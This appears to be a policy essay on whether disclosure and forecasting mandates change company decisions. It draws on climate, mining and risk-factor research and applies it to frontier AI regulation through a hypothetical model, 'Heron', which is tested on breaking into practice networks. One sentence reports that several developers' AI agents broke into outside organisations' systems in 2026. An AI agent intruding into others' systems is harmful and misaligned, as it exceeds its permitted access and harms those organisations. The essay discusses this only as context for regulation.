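Much of the evidence for empty disclosure comes from companies that chose to report. Bingler and co-authors used a machine-learning model to analyse reports from companies that had declared support for the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, the body whose recommendations New Zealand's standards follow. According to Gehricke and colleagues' summary, this support was mostly "cheap talk". Companies selectively reported climate information with little bearing on their finances, and some of what looked new may have been old information in a new layout.

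A sample of companies that report voluntarily, and can leave out whatever they like, doesn't show what companies would do under a mandate. Supporters of mandates cite the cheap-talk finding as an argument for one. But companies that volunteer are probably keener than average, so a mandate that brings in the reluctant ones could produce even worse reports.

The voluntary disclosures most relevant to a forecasting mandate are companies' estimates of what climate change will cost or earn them. *Are Climate-Related Financial Impact Disclosures Relevant to Equity Markets?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Brié and three co-authors, describes their study of a global sample of these estimates. Companies put the expected cost of climate risks high, at about 5 percent of their assets on average. But 42 percent of the estimates were of low quality or had explanations that did not support them, and some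 companies had entered placeholder figures such as "1" or "100". The estimates were mostly unrelated to share values, even after the researchers removed the worst ones. Investors reacted only to risks that companies described as imminent or likely.

Yet some of the forecasts were informative. Companies that expected larger gains from climate-related opportunities later earned more green revenue, at least in Europe, Asia and Oceania. Investors mostly ignored these estimates too, so a forecast can be informative and still have no effect through the stock market. The study did not test whether managers learned anything from making the forecasts.

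Scenario analysis has a slightly better record. Potter's *Beyond Disclosure* describes a study of American companies that reported voluntarily between 2018 and 2022. Investors placed a higher value on companies that analysed climate scenarios, and a higher value still if the analysis informed strategy. Potter takes this as evidence that scenario analysis is more than symbolic. It may be, but the study measured how investors valued the companies and did not observe the companies' decisions. Well-run companies may also be more likely both to analyse scenarios and to attract investors.

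In New Zealand, where scenario analysis is compulsory, companies told Gehricke and colleagues that it made them think harder about the long term. They also found it difficult to apply global scenarios to their own business. Many relied heavily on consultants to do the modelling, so much of the learning stayed with the consultants, as it did with the Gulf spill plans.

### Measurements and forecasts

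The British and American rules with measured effects each made companies publish a quantity that already existed, such as last year's emissions or the number of safety citations. Even in France, where Article 173 also covered investors' climate policies and the warming path their portfolios matched, the measured effect was on their current holdings.

Requiring companies to report measurements should change behaviour more than requiring forecasts, because a company usually has to act to improve a measurement but can make a forecast more reassuring by rewriting it. A mine owner who wants to report fewer injuries next year has to prevent some, or hide them and risk being caught by inspectors. Companies can also game measurements, for instance by closing an on-site power plant and buying electricity from someone else, but even that requires them to change their operations.

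France also has a law that is closer to a forecasting mandate. Grenelle II requires companies with more than 500 employees to publish their emissions, a reduction target and a plan for meeting it. Bourveau, Garel and Romec (2024), in *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure*, looked for reports from 2,124 private companies between 2014 and 2021. Only 53 percent had filed any. The law carried no fine until 2015, when one of €1,500 was introduced, and the researchers found no evidence of active enforcement. Companies in carbon-intensive industries were less likely to file.

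Among the companies that filed, 96 percent gave a target for their own emissions and those from the energy they bought. But 75 percent of the plans for cutting direct emissions contained no numbers, and only 17 percent of companies mentioned a time horizon. Companies that expected to cut emissions tended to do so, and the cuts were larger when the plan had numbers.

That last result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the requirement caused the cuts. Bourveau and colleagues could follow only the companies that had filed at least twice, and they warn that filing was in effect voluntary. A company that had already ordered a cleaner furnace would willingly predict a specific drop in emissions and then achieve it. There was also no group of similar companies outside the law to show what would have happened without it.

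| Rule or sample | Required? | What companies reported | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK carbon reporting (Downar and colleagues) | Yes | Past emissions | Emissions fell about 8% relative to other EU companies |
| US mine safety (Christensen and colleagues) | Yes | Past violations and accidents | Citations and injuries fell about 11% relative to other mines |
| French investors (Mésonnier and Nguyen) | Yes, comply or explain | Current exposure and climate policy | Fossil-fuel holdings fell 39% relative to other investors |
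| New Zealand funds (Gehricke and colleagues) | Yes | Emissions, scenarios and expected impacts | No significant fall in carbon intensity relative to uncovered funds |
| French emissions plans (Bourveau and colleagues) | Yes, but only 53% complied | Past emissions, targets and plans | Expected cuts matched actual ones to some extent; no comparison group |
| Supporters of the climate task force (Bingler and co-authors) | No | Selected climate information | Mostly "cheap talk" |
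| Financial-impact estimates (CLS Blue Sky Blog) | No | Expected costs and gains | 42% poor or unsupported; mostly unrelated to share values |
| Climate scenarios (Potter) | No | Scenario analysis and its use in strategy | Higher valuations; no decisions observed |

The mandates that required the most foresight have the weakest evidence of an effect, but neither New Zealand's rule nor the French plans were a fair test of forecasting. New Zealand's rule is new, and the French plans were barely enforced. Bank stress tests also require projections, but regulators tie capital requirements to the results, so it is hard to tell what the projections achieve alone. None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring a forecast from a company that already has to publish its measurements.

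### Cutbacks to climate mandates

Some of these questions may never be answered, because governments are scaling back the rules that researchers would need to study. In the United States, the SEC has stopped defending its climate-disclosure rule in court. California introduced its own requirements, to be phased in from 2026, but a federal appeals court has blocked Senate Bill 261, which covers climate-related financial risks, while it considers a challenge. The July 2026 evaluation by Gehricke and colleagues describes this key part of California's requirements as effectively paused. In December 2025, EU legislators agreed to cut the number of companies covered by the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive from about 50,000 to about 10,000.

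New Zealand is making some of the deepest cuts to mandatory climate disclosure. According to *Mandatory climate-related disclosures*, a page from the responsible ministry (MBIE), Cabinet agreed in October 2025 to remove fund managers from the regime and raise the threshold for listed companies from NZ$60 million to NZ$1 billion. Gehricke and colleagues expect the number of reporting organisations to fall from around 170 to fewer than 80.

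The effect of a disclosure rule can outlast the rule. In 2016, California made insurers disclose their fossil-fuel investments. According to Gehricke and colleagues, Miller and co-authors found that these insurers cut those investments by 20 percent relative to insurers not covered by the rule, and that the reduction remained after the state rescinded the rule. This is one case, and the reduction lasts unless insurers buy the investments back. In contrast, a company has to keep paying a team that monitors an AI model around the clock, and could disband it as soon as the rule that prompted it was rescinded.

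Companies may also do less if they expect a rule to be short-lived. More than 70 percent of the organisations surveyed in New Zealand in 2025 named regulatory uncertainty as a challenge. They rated the importance of climate change to their decisions over the next five years at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.7 among respondents in 2023. The two samples are not quite comparable, because the government announced its cuts while the 2025 survey was under way and some organisations that expected to leave the regime were reluctant to answer. Still, a developer would have a similar reason to wait before hiring staff for a Californian or New York duty that the White House wants to override.

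### What can be measured for AI

A study like the British one isn't feasible for frontier AI because only one of the eight developers named so far, Meta, has not signed the Code's safety chapter. Suppose researchers ranked all eight by how much they increased spending on safeguards, and Meta came last. If the Code had no effect and every ranking were equally likely, Meta would still come last one time in eight. Researchers usually want that chance to be one in twenty or less before they take a result seriously, but with only one unsigned company out of eight, it can't be lower than one in eight.

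Meta is a poor comparison because it still has to obey the AI Act. It also chose not to sign the Code, so its attitude to safety rules may differ from that of the signatories. New York's law won't provide a better comparison when it takes effect in January, because the large developers it covers already have nearly the same duties in California. Comparing the same companies before and after a rule is also unreliable, because other events can change their behaviour. Several developers' AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, which gave those developers a reason to tighten monitoring whatever the Code required.

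The climate and mining studies suggest expecting more from California's requirement to publish a summary of test results than from the EU's timeline estimate, because California's rule is closer to mine-safety reporting. But it lacks two features that probably helped in mining. Injuries mean much the same thing at every mine, whereas each AI developer picks its own tests. Everyone also agrees that fewer injuries are better, whereas if Heron's developer reports that the model got into two of ten practice networks, the result will alarm some readers and attract some customers.

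The best available evidence of whether the forecast itself changed decisions is probably inside the companies. Suppose Heron's developer had budgeted for four people to monitor the model's use and had twice refused requests for more. While preparing its estimate for the AI Office, it finds that the next tier could be 8 months away, and it then approves twelve people at a meeting whose minutes cite that date. This would be fairly good evidence of a changed decision, particularly because of the earlier refusals. It would be weaker if the meeting came just after a break-in, or if the company's lawyers had drafted the minutes with an inspector in mind.

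A regulator could also create its own comparison. If seven companies each file estimates for four risks, the AI Office could choose 14 of the 28 estimates by lottery for detailed questioning this year, leave the rest until next year, and compare how spending on safeguards changed in the meantime. This would measure only the effect of the questioning, since every company would still have to make every estimate. Companies might also move money from the other risks to those chosen for questioning, which would exaggerate the effect, but chance would decide which estimates were questioned. The office would have to start collecting spending figures before the draw.

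## Wording the requirement so that a forecast can prove wrong

A forecast can inform a regulator only if some outcome would count against it. Suppose Heron's developer tells the AI Office, "We expect substantially more capable models in coming years." Events are unlikely to prove this wrong, and nobody could use it to decide when the round-the-clock monitoring team has to be ready. The Code's timeline estimate has to be more definite, but the developer chooses much of its wording. American and British regulators have set open-ended requirements for thousands of companies, and much of what the companies wrote in response would fit almost any company.

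### Risk factors in American annual reports

Since December 2005, the SEC has required listed companies to describe in their annual reports the most significant factors that make them risky to invest in. It warned them against generic risks but let them choose the words. In its report for 2009, Eagle Materials, a maker of building materials, said that economic and market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets, which any company with a pension fund could have written. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) reports that an SEC reviewer called this "too broad and generic".

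*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) measured repetition in almost 76,000 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. In the median report, 67 percent of the words were in sentences that reused an eight-word phrase from the company's report of the year before. By a separate measure, 29 percent were in sentences containing stock phrases extremely common across companies. These figures cover the whole report and overstate the copying, because one reused phrase causes every word in its sentence to be counted. But text about risk factors scored relatively badly on both measures.

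Some repetition is harmless, since a factory on a flood plain still faces a flood risk a year later, but it is harder to excuse when circumstances have changed. Kingsley and Jaconi (2026), in *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility*, looked at the first quarterly reports that 427 large American companies filed after 2 April 2025, when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. SEC rules require companies to update their risk factors if anything material has changed, yet 333 reported no changes. Of the 94 that made updates, 81 mentioned trade policy. Some of the 333 may have had little exposure to tariffs or have covered them in a recent annual report, but that seems unlikely to explain why nearly four in five companies made no updates.

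When a new risk is too big to leave out, companies tend to copy each other. Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard studied what 3,000 companies wrote about Covid-19 between 2020 and 2023, in a paper quoted by the law firm Allen Matkins. They found that companies played "follow the leader" by copying the earliest disclosures, which produced considerable boilerplate.

### Whether specific wording tells readers more

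Hope and colleagues measured specificity by having software count the names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates in each company's risk factors, then dividing the count by the total number of words. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than a sentence saying that a geographic segment relies on one supplier. The risk factors in 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011 averaged about five such items per 100 words. Accounting students who rated a sample by hand broadly agreed with the software (a correlation of 0.51).

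Investors reacted more to the more specific reports. Share prices moved by an average of 4 percent, up or down, in the three days around a filing. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity added 0.08 percentage points to that movement, and dates and sums of money made the most difference. Companies that write specifically might have more volatile shares anyway, so the researchers compared each company's 2006 specificity score with its price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the rule existed. They found no link, so the effect looks real, though small.

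It also appeared only among companies that spent nothing on research and development. Companies with large research budgets wrote less specifically, presumably to avoid helping competitors. The difference between the two groups was statistically clear for trading volume but not for prices. Frontier developers spend heavily on research, so they have more reason than most to be vague in what they publish.

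Readers can learn from boilerplate if they notice when it changes. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, found that changes to annual reports predicted later earnings and bankruptcies, and that changes to the risk factors were especially informative about future returns. Investors overlooked these changes when the reports came out, and prices moved only when the news emerged in other ways. The Code requires a dated log of changes, which should make it harder for the AI Office to miss a revised estimate.

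A drafter should do more than demand extra names and numbers, because a company could raise its score by listing its offices. The sentence about Microsoft is specific but makes no prediction.

### Why vague wording pays

American law protects a company from some shareholder lawsuits over failed predictions if the predictions came with "meaningful" warnings. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) points out that the risk factors companies must disclose may count as such warnings. A general warning covers more possible failures than a specific one, so a company's lawyers have good reason to prefer it.

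Judges seem to reward companies for writing boilerplate. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018) read more than 500 court opinions for *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* and found that judges were less likely to fault risk factors that were long and unspecific. One judge reasoned that Motorola's were extensive and specific, "extending beyond eight pages". Another court accepted a company's text because it was "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had approved. The SEC was also less likely to query companies whose wording resembled that of others in their industry. These findings are correlations, and the court cases include only companies that were sued, but they fit the pattern of companies copying one another's wording.

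The AI Office could easily create the same incentive. If it has no fixed standard for a good timeline estimate, it will probably judge each one against the others, and the first one it accepts will become the template. It can prevent this by specifying in advance what an estimate must contain, including some parts that a rival cannot copy, such as the developer's own test results.

The requirement should make companies describe the consequences of a risk as well as its causes. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports controlled experiments in which specific detail about a risk's causes made people more willing to invest, while specific detail about its consequences made them less willing. A company free to choose therefore has an incentive to explain precisely why its models are improving but stay vague about the harm they might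 do, for example to a hospital's network.

### The British viability statement

Britain's viability statement is closer to a forecast. Since 2014, directors of listed companies have been expected under the UK Corporate Governance Code to state whether they have a "reasonable expectation" that the company will keep operating and pay its debts over a period they choose. According to guidance from the Investment Association (2016), which represents British fund managers, they must also explain how they assessed the company's prospects and why the period is appropriate. The requirement specifies an event and the company must supply a date, but directors don't have to give a probability, and "reasonable expectation" could mean 60 percent or 99 percent.

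Most companies assess their viability over three years. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees company reporting, covered 27 viability statements from the first year of the pandemic in its *Thematic Review* (2021), and 20 of them used that period. Companies mostly justified it by pointing to their budgets and strategic plans, which already ran for three years, so the statement required little new thinking. Some had prepared longer detailed cash-flow forecasts for other parts of the accounts but still assessed viability over three years. Three companies shortened their period because of the pandemic, at a time when investors had most to worry about.

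All 27 companies concluded that they were viable. At least seven came from a group the FRC had picked because their accounts disclosed serious uncertainty, or a difficult judgement, about whether they could stay in business. Eight gave only boilerplate about how their main risks affected viability. Seven named climate change as a main risk, but only two of those included it in their scenarios. In most cases the FRC couldn't check whether the scenarios matched the assumptions elsewhere in the accounts, because the companies had not put numbers on them.

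A few companies wrote forecasts that were much easier to check under the same rule. Cineworld, a cinema chain, described a scenario in which admissions started at 35 percent of their 2019 level when cinemas reopened in May 2021, rose to 75 percent by September and did not fully recover until 2024. Investors could compare these figures with ticket sales as they came in, though the clear wording did not keep Cineworld from filing for bankruptcy protection in September 2022.

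In 2021 the government proposed to absorb the viability statement into a stronger "resilience statement", which would be required by law and look five years ahead, with a further section on the longer term. By May 2022 it had dropped the fixed five years and gone back to letting companies choose the period. It put draft regulations before Parliament in July 2023 but withdrew them that October after companies objected to the extra reporting, so the viability statement stayed in place.

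### Carillion

The 2016 accounts of Carillion, a British construction and services company, included a clean audit opinion and a three-year viability statement, as Fuller (2018) noted in an accountancy magazine. In July 2017 the company announced an £845 million provision, mainly for losses on construction contracts. It went into liquidation on 15 January 2018, about a year into the three-year period.

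In December 2016, the FRC's Financial Reporting Lab cited Carillion as an example of good practice. According to the pensions magazine IPE, the Lab praised how Carillion's 2015 annual report explained its dividends, not its viability statement. The Lab liked how the report described the risks the board considered and the cash available to pay shareholders. The FRC later replied that the Lab's report contained investors' views, not the FRC's.

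Carillion's construction managers were keeping a tally of "hard risks", money in the budget that they thought the company was unlikely to recover. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2026) censuring Carillion puts the tally at about £172 million in autumn 2016 and more than £310 million by April 2017. The chief executive and finance directors knew about it but did not tell the rest of the board. Meanwhile, Carillion's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2016* (2017) carried a standard warning that forward-looking statements "involve risks, uncertainties and assumptions".

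A requirement to state the expected profit or loss on each major contract would have left these executives less room to mislead. At the Royal Liverpool hospital, the project team expected a £21 million loss while the budget showed a £13.6 million profit. The executives would have had to publish the loss or put their names to a figure that the company's own files contradicted. Better wording would not have made them honest, since they also published precise figures that were misleading, including a profit margin for the construction business.

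### Rewriting a vague forecast

A usable forecast has six parts: an event, a date, a probability or range, resolution criteria (terms written in advance for deciding whether the event happened), the assumptions behind the estimate, and what would change it. Suppose Heron's developer is filing on 1 January 2027. Heron got into two of the ten practice networks, and the next tier is set at five. The table starts with the vague sentence and adds one part at a time.

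| Part added | What the developer writes | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| None | "We expect substantially more capable models in coming years." | Almost everything |
| Event | "We expect to have a model that gets into at least five of our ten practice networks." | When |
| Date | "We expect to have it by 31 March 2028." | Whether "expect" means 51 percent or 95 percent |
| Probability | "The chance is 20 percent by 30 June 2027, 60 percent by 31 March 2028 and 80 percent by 31 December 2028." | What counts as getting in |
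| Resolution criteria | "A model gets into a network if it takes administrator control without human help in at least one of ten attempts, each using up to $1,000 of computing. We will use the January 2027 versions of the networks, switch off the model's safeguards, and test every new model within 30 days of finishing its training." | Why the developer believes 60 percent |
| Assumptions | "There is a 75 percent chance that our computing budget triples this year. If it does, the chance of reaching the tier by March 2028 is 70 percent. If it doesn't, the chance is 30 percent." | When to expect a new estimate |
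| What would change it | "We will revise these figures within two weeks if a model gets into four networks or if the budget increase falls through." | |

The three dates give more information than one would. If the model arrives in May 2027, an outcome that the forecast gave a one-in-five chance will have happened. If such outcomes kept happening, that would suggest the forecasts were poorly calibrated.

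The resolution criteria take the most work and are the easiest to neglect. The same model might get into three networks with $100 of computing per attempt and six with $1,000, so a developer that sets the budget after seeing the results can decide whether it has reached the tier. Without the 30-day limit, a developer could also avoid reaching the tier by delaying the test. The criteria should also name someone outside the company to choose replacement networks if the originals leak into a model's training data.

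A developer can use assumptions to avoid being proved wrong. If Heron's developer had written only "70 percent, assuming our computing budget triples", it could disown the forecast if the budget only doubled. A developer that lists enough assumptions can be almost sure that one of them will fail. Heron's developer avoids this by also giving a figure of 30 percent for the case where the budget doesn't triple, then weighting each figure by the probability of its case. The overall forecast is 60 percent (0.75 × 70 percent + 0.25 × 30 percent), which applies whatever happens to the budget.

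### The objection that numbers are falsely precise

A developer could object that the 60 percent is a guess that looks like a measurement. Nobody has a long record of similar models to show how often the next tier arrived within 15 months. An official might also plan around March 2028 as if the date were certain.

A numerical forecast can cover a wide range. A developer that knows very little can write "10 percent within six months, 90 percent within five years". The AI Office can see from this that it can't count on having much time, whereas it couldn't tell from "in coming years" how unsure the developer is.

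Some evidence suggests that people can tell how much they don't know. Since 2007, the bank Morgan Stanley has required its share analysts to give an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each company as well as a central one. Hope and colleagues studied 627 of these forecasts, in which the gap between the two extremes averaged 63 percent of the central value. When the gap was wider, the central forecast tended to miss by more a year later, but the link was modest. A gap 50 percentage points wider went with a miss about 5 or 6 points larger. The link also held only for companies that described their risk factors in specific terms. When the descriptions were generic, analysts still gave ranges, but the width of the range did little to predict the size of the miss. A required range is therefore more useful when the developer must also show the test results behind it.

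Scenarios can help where even a wide range would be arbitrary. The Gym Group, a chain of British gyms, ran a "reverse stress test", which starts from failure and works back to what would cause it. In its 2020 report it calculated that if a new lockdown began in November 2021 and never ended, it would reach its £100 million borrowing limit in March 2022. It gave no probability, but readers could still see how long the company could last. Heron's developer could similarly work out what would have to happen for a model to get into five networks before the monitoring team is in place, such as a new training method that doubles the success rate.

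A mandate should accept "we don't know" when that is the honest answer, but only with conditions. Without conditions, every developer would give that answer, including those with an estimate in their internal plans, much as British companies assessed viability over three years while holding longer forecasts. The mandate could require the developer to explain what it tried, what information it lacks and when it will try again. An answer such as "We have no test for this risk, and we expect to have one by September" is useful to a supervisor.

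The objection still has some force, because a precise forecast about a test can create false confidence about the world. The five practice networks may be easier to break into than a well-defended bank, or harder than many neglected hospitals, and careful resolution criteria won't settle which. The developer should state that uncertainty separately, because the 60 percent figure doesn't include it.

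The other is the probability of a rare disaster. Suppose one developer puts the yearly chance that its models cause a billion-dollar cyberattack at 0.1 percent, and another, with identical models, puts it at 1 percent. The chance of twenty years without such an attack is 98 percent under the first estimate and 82 percent under the second. Twenty quiet years would therefore hardly show which estimate was right, and no supervisor can wait that long. For harms like these, a regulator will learn more from forecasts of earlier steps, such as reaching the next tier, and from the developer's argument that its safeguards would hold.

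## Connecting the forecast to plans and budgets

A forecast can have a date, a probability and clear resolution criteria and still make no difference to what a company spends. The closest precedent for connecting forecasts to spending is Britain's Climate Change Act 2008. It lets the environment department, Defra, order infrastructure operators and public bodies to report how climate change will affect their work, what they propose to do about it and when, and how far they have carried out their earlier proposals. Defra used this Adaptation Reporting Power in the first round to order reports from water companies, airports, ports, electricity networks and others, but since then it has only invited organisations to report.

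### The compulsory round

Organisations in nine sectors filed 88 reports between October 2010 and March 2012. Reviewers at Cranfield University read all of them, about 6,700 pages in total (Jude, Drew and colleagues, 2017, *Delivering organisational adaptation through legislative mechanisms*).

The reviewers looked for eight attributes, such as whether an organisation's risk assessment led to priorities for action. They divided each attribute into narrower items and scored each item from 1 to 4. A report scored 1 if it contained no evidence on the item, 2 if it covered the item partly or with a doubtful method, and 3 if it covered the item fully. To score 4, the organisation also had to show that it had worked the item into its other business processes or plans. For example, a report scored 2 on action plans if it linked its main risks to responses but left gaps, and 3 if it gave timescales,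 resources or general responsibilities. A score of 4 required a detailed plan with all of these and monitoring.

Another item concerned whether writing the report had changed how the organisation managed climate risks. Jude and colleagues found evidence of a change in 78 percent of the reports, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds. The 78 percent appears to include every report that scored above 1, and an "indication of initial response" was enough for a 2. The evidence also came from the reports themselves. The reviewers took their items from Defra's official guidance, so organisations knew they were expected to describe a change, and they were writing for the department that had ordered them to report.

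The evaluators had also helped to run the scheme. They contributed to the guidance and designed the scoring, the lead author worked inside Defra's team, and Defra paid for the research. They disclose this and argue that their involvement gave them insights they could not have got from the reports alone, but it also gave them reasons to view the scheme favourably.

Many of the changes they list concern how organisations discussed and recorded risk. SP Energy Networks, an electricity company, had not explicitly considered climate risk before Defra's order, apart from some work with its trade association. Luton Airport held a workshop for directors and senior managers, and Northern Gas Networks put climate change on a risk register. These steps make it more likely that an organisation will eventually spend money or change a design, but it can also keep flooding on its risk register for ten years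 without raising a substation above flood level.

Some reports did describe physical measures, but the reporting duty did little to bring them about. Transport for London reported that its new buses had white roofs and opening windows to keep passengers cool, but it had introduced that specification about four years earlier, before Parliament passed the Act. Western Power Distribution was investing £31 million to protect substations from floods. But the floods of 2007 had already prompted heavy investment in many sectors, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, had allowed electricity distributors about £110 million for flood protection between 2010 and 2015. That allowance probably did more than the report to get the defences built.

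### Reporting becomes voluntary

Defra made the second round voluntary after organisations complained about the cost of reporting, and it dropped the independent review at the same time. It received fewer reports than in the first round. The number stayed roughly level in the third round, at 59, then rose to 83 in the fourth, excluding a pilot for local authorities. Those 83 reports came from about 80 percent of the organisations invited. In its *Strategy for the Fifth Round of Climate Adaptation Reporting* (2026), Defra takes the rise as a sign that compulsion is not the only reason organisations report.

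Defra's switch from compulsory to voluntary reporting can't show whether compulsion made organisations do more about climate risk. Defra stopped commissioning independent reviews at the same time as it stopped ordering reports, so either change could have caused even a clear fall in quality. The voluntary rounds also benefited from the compulsory one. About a quarter of all reporting organisations have reported in all four rounds, and many of them started because Defra ordered them to. A company that already has a risk assessment and somebody who knows how to update it will find it much easier to volunteer a second report.

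The number of reports is a poor guide to participation because one report can cover several organisations. The number of organisations reporting through a trade association rose from 23 in the first round to 139 in the fourth. These collective reports bring in small organisations that would not write their own, but Defra acknowledges that they can leave out detail about particular sites and services.

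A clearer weakness of the voluntary approach is that some important organisations stay out. Communications, petroleum and food companies declined to report voluntarily even in the first round, although many reporting organisations depended on them. Defra still finds gaps in food, telecommunications, energy and transport. A water company can plan carefully for a flood and still fail if its pumps rely on a phone network whose operator hasn't disclosed its weak points.

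Mandatory reporting might fill those gaps without improving the reports. In *Adaptation Reporting Power and Wider Reporting Landscape Synthesis*, a review for Defra, Brisley, Jones and colleagues (2025) concluded that compulsion would not necessarily fix uneven quality, which depends heavily on the design of the process and each organisation's capability. They looked in detail at four organisations' reports across all four rounds and found that most improved gradually, though four is a small sample.

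In March 2026 Defra proposed to use its power again, but only on selected organisations. It could order a report from an organisation that had declined to report in round four, one that would be reporting for the first time, or a critical infrastructure operator that had reported individually in round one but not since. Energy UK, the energy industry's trade body, objected in its response, *Strategy for the Fifth Round of Climate Adaptation Reporting* (2026), that the goals of compulsory reporting were unclear. ADEPT, which represents local-authority directors, suggested in *Strategy for ARP5* (2026) that it would be more useful to assess whether organisations had delivered the actions they had committed to. The consultation closed in May, and Defra then began analysing the responses, according to *Climate adaptation reporting* (2026).

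ADEPT's point is more useful for anyone drafting a mandate. Defra could act on it without a new law, because the 2008 Act already lets it demand an assessment of progress on earlier proposals.

### Plans without money

Tozer, Berthiaume and Hollier (2025), in *Value for Money Evaluation of Adaptation Reporting Power 4 (ARP4)*, surveyed the organisations that took part in the fourth round of adaptation reporting. Of the 101 they approached, 57 answered, three only in part. The median cost of a report was £6,400. Organisations that did all the work themselves typically spent £5,100, while those that also paid for outside help, such as consultants, typically spent £43,000.

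Of the 48 organisations that answered a question about their adaptation plans, 28 (58 percent) said that taking part had made them more ambitious, though only three said "greatly". In the private sector, 7 of 16 (44 percent) reported more ambition. Nine of the ten local authorities that answered did so, and without them the overall share falls to about half.

The report prompted 41 of 52 organisations to write or update a strategy or action plan, but only 17 to allocate new resources, such as staff time, and just one of those did so "to a great extent". Ten said it had helped them secure funding, though the question covered only money to continue existing training.

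Public-sector respondents reported more ambition than private-sector ones but were less likely to have found new resources. Less than a quarter said they had allocated new resources, compared with nearly half in the private sector. Local authorities were the most ambitious group, yet they were also less likely than others to find new resources. The groups are small, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but a supervisor who asked only about ambition would have misjudged which organisations were most likely to act.

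The survey has other limitations. Respondents reported costs and benefits from memory, and nobody verified their answers. They had volunteered both to report and to answer questions about it, so they were probably keener than average. Tozer and colleagues had no comparison group of organisations that had not taken part, some of which may have strengthened their plans anyway. They describe their findings as "indicative rather than definitive".

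They nevertheless concluded that there was evidence of value for money. This verdict depends partly on their standards, under which a result between 40 and 60 percent for increased ambition counted as "good", so even the private sector's 44 percent would have passed. Of 32 respondents that had reported in earlier rounds, 12 said the measures planned in their reports had reduced their climate risk, 13 said it was too early to tell and 7 said the measures had not. Some respondents also complained that reporting had taken resources away from the work of becoming more resilient.

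### American plans for toxic chemicals

The best evidence that compulsory planning can change what companies do comes from American factories. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted management-based regulation for toxic chemicals, which required plants to review their production processes and plan how to reduce the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, used differences between states to estimate the laws' effect on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under these laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical.

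This is much stronger evidence than the British surveys, which collected opinions about ambition, because Bennear measured pounds of chemicals and compared plants covered by the laws with plants that weren't. However, the plants reported their own figures, and states that passed planning laws may have put pressure on polluters in other ways at the same time. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted such programmes and also found strong evidence that they can affect pollution.

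The result may not carry over fully to AI. A factory that uses less solvent also buys less, so some of its plans will pay for themselves. Protecting an AI model from theft costs money every month and brings no return unless somebody tries to steal it. Under Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning, a duty to plan would often be enough for the factory but not for the developer.

Planning may also achieve less with each repetition, because a plant that has already made the easy savings has fewer left to find. In Britain, some organisations in the fourth round reported smaller benefits than before, partly because managing climate risk had become routine. Most of those that could compare rounds, however, saw no change or an improvement. AI developers may take longer to reach diminishing returns, since each risk tier requires safeguards they have not built before.

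### An owner, a budget, a trigger and a board decision

None of these studies tested which features of a plan lead to action. But they suggest where plans stall, which can help a drafter decide what to require with every forecast.

Someone has to be responsible for acting on the forecast. At North Tyneside Council, one officer did most of the work for the fourth-round report over 25 days. The council identified 120 climate risks, and the resulting strategy helped get adaptation onto its corporate risk register. One committed person can do a lot, but the work could easily stop if that person left. By the time Tozer and colleagues ran their survey the following summer, some of their contacts at reporting organisations had already gone. A mandate should therefore attach responsibility to a post, such as head of security, and require the company to report who holds it. ADEPT had a similar concern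 about public bodies about to be abolished, and asked that reporting help keep attention on adaptation while their duties pass to successors. The post also needs the authority to spend money, because an environmental officer who can write a good flood strategy may not be able to order the pumps.

A developer should budget for its planned safeguards before it needs the money. Britain's energy networks, for example, must submit climate adaptation strategies as part of the process in which Ofgem sets their price controls, so the regulator that receives the plan can also allow money for it. No AI regulator controls what developers charge, but one could require them to state how much each planned safeguard will cost and to show that sum in an approved budget. For climate adaptation, Jude and colleagues similarly suggest compulsory reporting of indicators such as water companies' planned and actual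 investment in resilience. If a developer planned to spend $20 million by June and has spent $2 million, an official can see the problem even if they can't judge the technology.

The filing date matters for the same reason. In the first British round, only the water companies' reports arrived in time to inform the national climate risk assessment. Fourth-round participants complained most often about timing, including deadlines that clashed with other regulatory cycles. If a company files its forecast a month after the board settles next year's budget, any response to the forecast may have to wait eleven months for funding.

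A plan should also state which forecast will trigger which action. "We will review our security if the risk increases" leaves the decision until a new model is nearly ready and delay has become expensive. It is easier to agree in January, before anyone knows which product the security work will delay, that the work will start if the forecast chance of reaching the next tier within a year rises to 10 percent. The company should be able to depart from the rule if circumstances change, provided it records why and tells the supervisor before the work was due to start.

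Board approval makes the plan more likely to survive a conflict with other priorities. Supporters of compulsory adaptation reporting warned that boards would give too little support to reports that Defra requested but did not require. In the fourth round, some organisations said reporting was a low priority because it was voluntary and senior staff engagement was low. But board approval does little good if directors don't understand what they are approving. Carillion published a viability statement while its executives kept their tally of doubtful contract income from the rest of the board. Directors should see the test results, the cost of the safeguards and the time needed to build them. The minutes should record what they decided, including any refusal to fund the safeguards.

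### When the work takes longer than the warning

On 1 January 2027, Heron's developer filed a forecast giving a 20 percent chance that by the end of June 2027 it would have a model that gets into five practice networks, and a 60 percent chance that it would have one by the end of March 2028. Suppose the developer has also decided that it must protect such a model against theft by a well-funded criminal group. Replacing hardware, vetting staff and rebuilding the access controls will take twelve months and cost $21 million. The protection has to be ready when the model exists, even if its release is a long way off, because a thief could copy the model from the company's servers.

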